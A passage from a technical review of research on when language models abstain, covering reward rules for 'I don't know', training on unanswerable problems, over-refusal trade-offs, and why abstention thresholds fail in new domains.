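Son and colleagues measured how activations changed between prompts a model refused and matching answerable prompts, for both safety and knowledge refusals. In six versions of three models, the cosine between the two changes peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A decision rule learned from safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A rule learned from knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

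The two papers measured different things. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models refused both problem prompts and answered both matching ones. Their directions therefore partly reflect the difference between refusing and answering. Du and Hu's models almost never refused the impossible problems outright, so their impossibility direction reflects a property of the problem. The findings are compatible if models detect different problems in different ways but use some of the same mechanisms when they decline to answer.

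Son and colleagues also found that knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated mainly in the final layers. The direction shared by both favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between them favoured "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Adding the part specific to one kind of refusal could change the explanation a model gave for refusing the same prompt.

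Many of the study's knowledge prompts combine two reasons for abstaining. They ask about people, documents or other things that do not exist, so the premise is false and the model also lacks information about the subject. The study compares these prompts with safety refusals, but it cannot show whether a model represents an invented country differently from an obscure real one.

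## What training on one reason does to the others

A model trained to abstain for one reason may not abstain for another, depending largely on which refusals the training rewards. Teaching it to decline unsolvable maths problems may not stop it from inventing a date for Marie Curie's thesis defence, and teaching it to decline questions about facts it does not know may not lead it to correct a false premise.

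### When a refusal pays

Reasoning models get much of their skill in mathematics from reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Guessing can therefore maximise reward, because even a wild guess is occasionally right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, credit this point to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

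Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, added a reward for refusing. Under their rule, a refusal earns 1 if the problem is unanswerable, and an answer earns 1 if the problem is answerable and the answer is correct. Everything else earns 0. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a problem has a chance u of being unanswerable, and that the model has a chance p of solving it if it is answerable. The average rewards are

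answering: (1 − u)p

refusing: u

so refusing pays better only when

u > p/(1 + p).

On a very hard problem that is almost certainly sound, with u = 0.02 and p = 0.05, answering earns 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 on average and refusing earns 0.02. The model therefore does better by answering, even though it will be wrong about 95% of the time. This rule rewards a model for spotting faulty problems, but not for admitting that it can't solve a sound one. The question about Curie's thesis is plainly sound, so u is close to zero, and a model following the rule should give a date even if it has almost no idea what the date is.

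A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If a is the overall chance that a direct answer is right, answering earns a − λ(1 − a) on average, and the model should abstain when

a < λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the model should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example above a is 0.049, so it should abstain there too. Arora and colleagues get the same effect by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate score c for abstaining, so the model should abstain when a < c. Setting c to 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 4. Neither version requires labelling questions as answerable or unanswerable.

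R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model to give the correct answer to questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, as described in *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026). The target for the thesis question is therefore "I don't know" only if the model being trained got the date wrong.

None of these rules teaches a model to correct a false premise. Shi and colleagues' program accepts only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal. If their training had included the question about Curie's Peace Prize, those words would have scored 1 and "She never won it" would have scored 0. A penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from naming a year, but only if the training includes such questions or the model's confidence in the year is already low. Wagner's tests on CREPE suggest that its confidence often won't be low, because the models were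 about as confident on questions with false premises as on sound ones. R-Tuning would replace an invented year with "I don't know", which doesn't correct the user either.

### Training on unanswerable mathematics

Shi and colleagues built the SUM dataset from a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable by deleting a condition, making one vague or contradictory, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged 87% correctly edited, so about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may have rewarded the model for declining to answer a problem it could have solved.

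The researchers trained four models only on answerable problems, then trained them again with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Ordinary training nearly eliminated refusals. On UMWP, a separate set of faulty word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The table compares the two kinds of training, with ordinary training first in each cell. The first three columns of figures show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable word problems.

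| Model | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned little from the 10% mixture, but it refused most unanswerable questions when the share rose to 30%.

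The SelfAware results are the most surprising, because the training contained only mathematics and SelfAware includes questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, and all their answerable tests were in mathematics and physics, so they did not measure how often the trained models refused answerable factual questions. A model that said "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would score 100% on this version of SelfAware, so a score of 99% doesn't show that the model can tell which questions to refuse.

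The reward rule also gives a reason to expect some over-refusal. If a model can't tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones, its best estimate of u is the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. If that share is 10%, the model should refuse whenever its chance of solving an answerable problem is below 11%. At 30%, the cut-off rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should refuse unless it is certain of success. Training on a large share of unanswerable problems can therefore teach a model to give up on hard problems that have answers.

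Raising the share from zero to 50% lowered average accuracy on the answerable tests from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36% to 25% for the Llama model. This fits the prediction, although the models trained at 50% also had fewer solvable problems to learn from.

### Adding factual questions, and removing the instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a mixture that included TriviaQA and mathematics problems, with a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. Their reward for short answers is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for any refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. A model therefore scores higher on average by refusing when its chance of being right is below 10%, whatever the reason for that low chance.

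They also tested the models on answerable factual questions. On TriviaQA, the main version of their training raised Qwen3-4B's correct answers from 33.7% to 45.4% and cut its wrong answers from 65.9% to 28.9%. The remainder, presumably mostly refusals, grew from under 1% to about 26% and may include some questions the model could previously answer. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

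The same model's refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions rose from 53.9% to 96.5%. This shows that a model can refuse far more often without losing correct answers on a general trivia test. The training covered both factual questions and faulty mathematics, so it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough.

The models learned to refuse much faster than to answer. During training of the other model, MiMo-7B, the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply within the first 40 steps, and correct answers rose substantially only after that. A model can give the same short reply to every unknown question, but it has to learn each new fact or method separately.

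Refusal learned this way can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero, so the model had not learned to refuse without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt. Shi and colleagues attached a similar instruction to every question, so their high refusal rates may depend on it too.

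### Training on the model's own errors

An and colleagues tested R-Tuning on Llama 3 8B, using training questions from TriviaQA. They compared it with simply telling the model to abstain when uncertain, using two F1 scores. One measures how well the model answers questions that the original model got right, and the other measures how well it abstains on questions that the original model got wrong. All the test questions had recorded answers.

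| Method | TriviaQA, answering | TriviaQA, abstaining | Natural Questions, answering | Natural Questions, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 78.7 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| R-Tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| GeoDe | 80.9 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 78.4 |

R-Tuning greatly improved abstention on TriviaQA with little loss in answering ability. On Natural Questions, which the training didn't cover, abstention also improved, but answering ability got worse.

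An and colleagues attribute part of the over-refusal to noisy labels, since a question can be labeled known because of a lucky guess or unknown because of a badly formatted answer. Their method, GeoDe, trains a probe to separate known from unknown questions and keeps only the 25% of examples farthest from the boundary between them. This recovered about half of the answering score that R-Tuning had lost on Natural Questions, so some of the over-refusal came from the labels rather than from training on errors.

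Cleaner labels may not help with every error. Cheang and colleagues separated errors driven by misleading associations from errors without any learned association, and trained Llama 3 8B to refuse each kind. They paired 1,000 errors of one kind with refusals, added 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep, and tested it on 200 examples of each type.

After training on errors without associations, the model refused 82% of new examples of that kind, but only 28% of the association-driven errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when an association had misled it than when it was right. The training would help when the model is asked for an obscure person's birthplace, but would do little to stop it from claiming that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

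Training in the other direction worked even less well. A model trained on association-driven errors refused 33% of new ones and 23.5% of errors without associations. Cheang and colleagues explain that association-driven errors have little in common internally, so what a model learns from one does not transfer to another. Both kinds of error are out-of-knowledge, and R-Tuning would give them the same label.

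### What each stage of training changes

Most models go through several stages of training after they learn to continue text. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention across these stages using Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, and the main comparison uses the 8-billion-parameter version.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written responses. This raised abstention in most of AbstentionBench's scenarios, but sharply reduced it for questions whose context lacked necessary details.
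2. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two responses. Abstention generally kept improving, again with missing context as the exception.
3. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model is rewarded for correct mathematics and for following instructions. Abstention declined.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few examples with missing context. If so, a model can learn from ordinary training to recognise questions about an unknowable future or questions with a false premise, while becoming worse at noticing that a passage lacks the answer. The results were consistent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

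Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training is meant to help with. Raising the reasoning limit of one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but abstention did not improve on shortened GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

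Two pairs of models are a small sample, but newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of six models. Overall, the instruction-tuned versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did better on answerable ones.

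These comparisons mostly concern questions that no version of the model should answer directly. Reasoning may affect out-of-knowledge questions differently, because it helped the leading models in Calderon and colleagues' tests recall more facts.

### Paying for abstention without causing collapse

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning works badly when a model gets some reward for abstaining. Early in training, a small model solves few problems, so it earns more by abstaining than by trying. Once it abstains almost every time, it makes too few attempts to learn from its successes. With c set to 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a simpler maze task, where the fallback was a safe square near the start, the agent stopped using the square when the reward for it was 0.1 and went there every time when the reward was 0.3 or more.

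Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with a different objective for each problem:

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from always abstaining. The second term also falls without limit as the chance of a wrong answer approaches 1. With c at 0.4, the same Qwen model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

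The new objective also changes how often a model should try a problem. Suppose the model has a fixed chance q of solving it and can only choose how often to try. If q is at least c, it should always try. If q is lower but not zero, the objective is highest when it tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, that is 40% of the time, whereas under the simple reward rule it should never try. The extra attempts cause some errors but also give the model a chance to improve.

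Arora and colleagues trained one model for several levels of caution, each with its own value of c and prompt sentence. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems when told always to attempt an answer. When told to "be quite careful and avoid guessing", it gave wrong answers to 8.9%, while its share of right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

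The GracefulRL experiments reverse the direction of transfer in the SUM experiments. SUM trains a model to refuse faulty problems, while GracefulRL uses mathematics to train it to abstain when it is likely to fail. Arora and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained model on a sample of AbstentionBench. Its average F1 score for abstention was 0.472 with the least cautious of four prompts and 0.677 with the most cautious. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.590.

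Some of that improvement may come from abstaining more often in general. About 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a system that abstained on every question would have an F1 of about 0.62 over the whole sample. The comparison is approximate because the paper averages F1 across datasets, but it suggests that 0.677 is a modest result.

The scoring also differed between the two models. The trained model got credit only for the exact reply "I don't know", while a language model judged whether the instruction-tuned model had abstained in any form. This probably put the trained model at a disadvantage. The benchmark's labels probably did too, because they count abstention on any answerable question as a mistake, and Arora and colleagues point out that their model learned to abstain on sound problems it couldn't solve.

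### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning on an unanswerable question and then kept going. Their reward, called SURE, discourages this. If a response contains n sentences of reasoning and first mentions missing information in sentence k, its reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

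where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning never mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

If a model notices the gap at sentence 10 but continues to sentence 40 before correctly abstaining, it earns a reward of 0.625, compared with about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. The deduction for continuing also applies when the model wrongly suspects a gap in a sound problem and then solves it, so the reward could discourage a model from reconsidering a mistaken doubt.

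Three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion were trained on examples from AbstentionBench and on math problems each missing one value. On average, SURE improved abstention by 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but it shortened the reasoning much less.

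They also compared different reasons for abstaining within AbstentionBench. The next table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter models, with subjective and false-premise questions grouped together.

| Training | Abstained, subjective or false premise | Abstained, other reasons | Right on answerable, subjective or false-premise sets | Right on answerable, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
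| No further training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Correctness with a length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

Every method improved abstention in both groups, but all still did worse on subjective and false-premise questions. SURE detects statements that information is missing, which suits a problem with a deleted number better than a question about a prize that Curie never won. The correctness reward produced more abstention, but also more failures on answerable questions from the same datasets.

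These figures are weak evidence of transfer between reasons, because the training data also came from AbstentionBench. Subjective and false-premise questions together made up only 17% of the 500 test questions from that benchmark, and the results do not separate the two types.

SURE was also more selective than Liu and colleagues' probe-based method for interrupting reasoning. On 1,000 held-out questions, a Qwen3-4B model with the probe abstained correctly 79.2% of the time, about the same as without it, and abstained unnecessarily 33.3% of the time. With SURE training, those rates were 83.4% and 18.4%.

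### Removing facts that the model lacks

Training can encourage guessing even when none of the training questions call for abstention. A model trained to imitate detailed answers containing facts it doesn't know may learn to supply such details whether or not it knows them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove the unknown facts from the training examples.

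Their most effective method, Recall Rewrite, divides each example response into separate claims. Another model writes five questions for each factual claim, and the model in training answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. The other model then rewrites the response without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed.

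Becker and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with Recall Rewrite by asking for 500 biographies and for information about 500 other subjects.

| Test and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Other subjects, ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Other subjects, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

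The trained model was more reliable when it answered, but its biographies contained only about half as many supported claims. It mostly refused to describe subjects about which the ordinary model had invented facts, though it also refused some well-known subjects that it could have described. FActScore, a commonly used measure, rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies, but about 50 of those 76.4 points came from refusals, which are scored as perfect responses.

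Recall Rewrite checks whether a model can recall a claim consistently, not whether the claim is true. A popular misconception in an example response would probably pass if the model had also learned it. The method therefore reduces the pressure to invent missing facts, but it can leave false premises and association-driven errors in the training data.

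## Why abstention policies fail in a new domain

An abstention policy can stop working without any change to the model when users bring questions or texts unlike the ones developers tuned the policy on. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) measured an early case in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* by training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, then testing it on simple "where" and "when" questions about single sentences that describe events.

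Some of the unanswerable questions had a tempting wrong answer in the sentence. In one, a woman goes to Mexico after losing her seat in an election, and the question asks where she lost it. Others had no tempting answer, such as one where the sentence says a man was arrested for his crimes but gives no date, and the question asks when he was arrested. The table shows how often three versions of the model abstained on unanswerable questions.

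| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | New questions, wrong candidate present | New questions, no candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.4% | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Entailment with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2% | 46.4% | 75.6% |
| Entailment with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 47.2% |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 usually gave some phrase as a time or place even when the sentence contained neither. This may be partly because it had little practice with questions that lacked a plausible wrong answer. SQuAD 2.0's question writers had to make sure that each paragraph contained one.

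The entailment training used pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. It barely changed the result on SQuAD 2.0 but more than doubled abstention on the new questions. Merging "supports" and "does neither" into one label gave the best result on SQuAD 2.0 but a much worse one elsewhere, so a developer who chose by SQuAD 2.0 score would have picked the wrong model.

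Sulem and colleagues evaluated only the final responses, so we can't tell from their results why the policy failed. The right fix depends on whether the new questions call for abstention for different reasons, the threshold no longer suits the scores, or the scores no longer rank the questions correctly.

### The mix of reasons changes

A policy's overall recall is an average of its recall on each reason, weighted by how common the reason is:

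overall recall = sum over reasons of (share of the reason × recall on that reason).

Suppose an abstention policy detects missing text well, false premises poorly and gaps in the model's knowledge very poorly. Its developers test it on a document-search tool and then use it in a general assistant.

| Reason | Recall | Share in document search | Contribution | Share in assistant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
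| Missing text | 0.90 | 80% | 0.720 | 10% | 0.090 |
| False premise | 0.40 | 15% | 0.060 | 30% | 0.120 |
| Missing knowledge | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 | 60% | 0.060 |
| Overall | | | 0.785 | | 0.270 |

Overall recall falls from 0.785 to 0.27, although the model, the threshold and the recall for each reason are unchanged. The policy was always bad at detecting questions beyond the model's knowledge, but the first test contained too few of them to lower overall recall much.

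When the text lacks an answer, a model's overall abstention rate also depends on how often the text contains a wrong candidate. In the tests by Sulem and colleagues, the three-label model abstained on 46.4% of the new questions with a wrong candidate and 75.6% of those without one. The two kinds were almost equally common, so its overall rate was about 61%. It would have been 49% if nine in ten questions had a candidate, and 73% if only one in ten did. Yatskar's comparison of SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC showed that real datasets also differ widely in their mix of unanswerable questions.

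The share of answerable questions also matters. It doesn't affect recall, but it does affect the proportion of abstentions that are justified. Suppose the policy with recall of 0.785 also abstains on 5% of the questions it should answer. If half of all questions call for abstention, 94% of its abstentions are justified. If only one question in 20 does, the figure falls to 45%.

### The threshold is in the wrong place

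Suppose a detector gives answerable questions scores from 1 to 3 and unanswerable ones scores from 5 to 7, and the system abstains when the score is above 4. In a new domain with longer passages, every score rises by 4. The detector still ranks every unanswerable question above every answerable one, so its AUROC is still 1.0, but the system now abstains on every question. Raising the threshold to 8 fixes the problem.

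*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that when a policy is carried from one dataset to another, moving its threshold doesn't change how the items are ranked. Kamath and colleagues measured BERT's overconfidence on unfamiliar datasets, which can make a system answer when it should abstain.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* tests how much of the loss in a new domain comes from the threshold. The researchers kept each activation direction and reset only the threshold, using 800 labelled examples from the new dataset. They chose the threshold with detection and false-alarm rates closest to perfect. This improved results on new passage datasets by 2.7% to 23.7%, leaving performance on average 2.6% below that of directions calculated from the new dataset.

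The reset also helped when they used the same directions on SelfAware and CREPE. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Source of the direction | SelfAware, old threshold | SelfAware, reset | CREPE, old threshold | CREPE, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 57 | 74 | 46 | 62 |
| RepLiQA | 54 | 79 | 37 | 61 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| MuSiQue | 46 | 71 | 36 | 59 |

The reset raised every score by at least 15 points, though the CREPE scores remained low.

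Labelled examples from a new domain may not be available. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the threshold at the median score of unlabelled questions from the new dataset. The paper compares this with two ways of training Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether a passage is sufficient. One uses a small network to edit the model's activations, and the other, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights. The table shows average accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue.

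| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, threshold reset | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained added weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

When moved to a new dataset, both trained versions did worse than the unmodified model, which scored 71.3% when asked whether the passage was sufficient. But the comparison favours the direction, because only it got a new threshold.

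A follow-up by Luo and colleagues suggests that resetting the abstention threshold for a new domain can help. They trained an editing network on MuSiQue to make the model either answer or reply that it could not, then tested it on αNLI and HellaSwag. In αNLI, the model picks the likelier explanation of two observations, and in HellaSwag, the likelier continuation of a text. A quarter of the test items had too little information, so the researchers reset the threshold to make the model abstain on the quarter that scored lowest for having enough information. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 74.4% on HellaSwag and from 73.3% to 81.0% on αNLI.

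The score had transferred well. For a network trained on αNLI and tested on HellaSwag, the score's AUROC was 0.934 with or without the network's edits active. Luo and colleagues conclude that the transfer loss came from the decision rule and the answers. With its own threshold set the same way, the unmodified model reached 78.4% on HellaSwag and 81.5% on αNLI, so correcting the trained model's threshold didn't make it better than the model it started from.

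Training on more varied data can produce a better initial threshold. When Luo and colleagues trained on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, without increasing the total number of examples, over-refusal on HellaSwag fell from 26.9% to 9.9%. Accuracy was 74.4% without a reset, and a reset made no further difference.

To set a threshold without labels, the operator has to know how common unanswerable questions are. Luo and colleagues could use the median only because exactly half their passage questions were unanswerable. If 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a median threshold makes the system abstain on 50. Even if it ranks the questions perfectly, it abstains on 30 of the 80 answerable ones. A change in the share of unanswerable questions can therefore also make a threshold wrong.

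Other work from 2026 also distinguishes ranking answers well by confidence from setting a good threshold for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports better confidence ranking but negative overall utility on Natural Questions when the calibration came from another dataset. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests thresholds designed to guarantee a limit on errors. Thresholds set on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro were so strict that a Qwen model and a Gemma model answered no questions on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test.

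The same paper reports that its system answered no questions after moving from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and concludes that thresholds can't transfer between such datasets. But the system also answered none when the threshold came only from labelled TriviaQA examples, so the imported threshold can't be the whole explanation. The limit on errors may have been too strict for the available examples.

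A model that abstains too readily may still have the right answer. Tran and colleagues added a misleading sentence to passages for models trained on SQuAD 2.0. This made the models switch from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 15% to 21% of the answerable questions, though their second choices on those questions still had an average F1 of 43% to 48%. Removing the option to abstain raised RoBERTa's F1 on all the altered passages from 58.0% to 75.1%, compared with 70.5% for a version trained without unanswerable questions. Removing that option helps only if every question has an answer, so a usable threshold would also have to keep the correct abstentions.

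### The ranking is lost

If an abstention score ranks questions in the wrong order, changing the threshold will not fix the ranking. The ranking can go wrong when the unanswerable questions in training share a cue that is missing in the new domain.

The clearest cue is an empty passage. Zhang and colleagues trained two sets of classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same questions, labels and answerable examples for both. For one set, they kept each unanswerable question's original passage, which discussed the subject without giving the answer. For the other, they deleted that passage. They then calibrated both sets on the same labelled examples with real passages, so that threshold placement would favor neither set.

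| Dataset and model | AUROC, passages kept | AUROC, passages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.934 | 0.904 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.992 | 0.978 |

For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, deleting the passages raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.3% to 7.7%. Adjusting the threshold can't undo this, because the two sets of classifiers rank the questions differently.

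Testing on more empty passages would have hidden the problem. In cross-validation on the SQuAD 2.0 training articles, classifiers trained with deleted passages had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 when the unanswerable test questions also lacked passages. When those questions had real passages, the classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer. The nearly perfect scores were therefore almost useless for choosing a layer that would work on real text.

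The difference also affected the answers users would receive. Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to block some of Qwen's answers on SQuAD 2.0's development set. The filter trained with deleted passages blocked 1,060 exactly correct answers, compared with 558 for the filter trained with the passages kept. The first filter also blocked more answers to unanswerable questions, 864 against 762, but not enough to make up for the loss. Overall F1 was 78.7% with the first filter, 82.7% with the second and 81.5% with no filter.

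These results come from two models and two English datasets. With a simpler classifier, or at another layer, deleted passages sometimes gave slightly better predictions than real ones. Deleting a passage also shortens the input and removes its subject matter, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes misled the classifier. RepLiQA is weaker evidence than SQuAD 2.0, because a classifier can predict most of its labels from the wording of the questions alone.

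Models can learn a similar shortcut from irrelevant passages. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model trained to abstain on random wrong documents learned a general association with refusing and did not learn to check the document against the question. Abdumalikov and colleagues' T5 model, trained on random passages, failed in the same way.

Ranking can also depend on model size. Luo and colleagues calculated a direction from αNLI, where they had created insufficient items by replacing the observations with unrelated text. On RepLiQA, this direction had an AUROC of 0.465 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.795 in the 7B version. A direction from RepLiQA scored 0.552 on SQuAD 2.0 in the smaller model and 0.913 in the larger one. Resetting the threshold would therefore have been nearly useless for the smaller model but quite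 effective for the larger one.

All these tests concern passages that lack an answer. Rankings are even less reliable when the new domain introduces a new reason for abstaining. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred well between datasets with the same reason for abstaining but erratically between datasets with different reasons.

### An unanswerable example in the prompt

An easy way to adapt a model to a new domain is to put a few worked examples in its prompt. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested this on 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 614 test questions came from physicians who had read the reason for a scan but not the resulting report. The reports didn't answer 154 of these questions.

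The researchers first gave the models two answerable examples, then added an unanswerable one. Its question was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. With this third example, the models abstained on 272 answerable questions that they had answered before, counting each model's response separately.

The models showed no clear tendency to withdraw poor answers, as they should have if the example had taught them to recognise their weak ones. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the answers that the models kept. After adjustment for differences between models, the gap was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.084, which includes zero. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5.

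The models gave 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions overall, dropping 73 and adding 18. Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the 55. Twelve of the 13 models abstained more often on answerable questions, but only seven gave fewer false answers.

The new abstentions, however, fell disproportionately on unanswerable questions. Before the third example, the models gave about 340 answers to unanswerable questions and about 5,350 to answerable ones. The example removed about 21% of the first group and 5% of the second. The models apparently had some information about which reports lacked an answer, and the example made them act on weaker signs that an answer was missing, which resembles a change in threshold. Many good answers were still lost, because the models had been answering far more answerable questions than unanswerable ones.

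Sinha and McDonald separate this effect from any change in the quality of the answers. If d is the change in a question's score and n is the number of questions, then

change in F1 = (1/n) × (sum of d over answerable questions answered both times) + (1/n) × (sum of d over all other questions).

Adding the unanswerable example lowered average F1 by 0.0126. Changes in whether the model answered contributed −0.0127, and changes in the quality of its answers contributed +0.0001.

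The study used one dataset and one unanswerable example, always in third place. A different example might lead to more selective abstention, and some of the effect might come from adding any third example. Still, the experiment shows that a single example can make a policy worse for a particular use while overall F1 barely changes.

### Finding the cause

To find out why a policy has failed, an operator can label each question in a sample from the new domain with the reason to abstain, if any, and then run the policy on the sample.

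1. Compare recall on each reason with its value in the old domain. If every value is about the same, the mix of reasons explains the fall in overall recall. The policy needs better detection of whichever reasons have become common.
2. If recall on a reason has fallen, calculate the AUROC for that reason against questions the system should answer. If it has held up, the threshold is probably wrong. A new threshold chosen on half the sample should then work on the other half.
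3. If the AUROC has fallen too, a new threshold can't restore the old performance. The next step is to look for a cue in the training data, for example by testing the detector on passages that discuss the subject without answering the question, and to retrain with such passages if it fails.

The AUROC has to be computed separately for each reason to abstain because the overall value also depends on the mix of reasons. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.95 for missing text, 0.60 for false premises and 0.55 for missing knowledge. With the shares from the invented example above, its overall AUROC would be 0.88 in document search and 0.61 in the assistant. An operator who saw only the overall figures would wrongly conclude that the score had become worse at ranking questions.

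The comparison should also cover every topic that shares a threshold. In a test with invented scenarios, Zhang and colleagues added either useful evidence or an irrelevant sentence to a short background text. Within each scenario, their classifiers ranked the useful evidence higher almost every time. But with the threshold from training, average accuracy on the two classes was 64% for Qwen and 59% for Gemma. A threshold chosen on other scenarios raised accuracy to 90% and 92%.

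A perfect ranking within each topic doesn't guarantee that any single threshold will work across topics. If the scores for sufficient and insufficient text are 5 and 3 in one topic but 2 and 1 in another, each pair is in the right order, but no threshold separates all four correctly. Computing the AUROC over all the topics together would reveal this.

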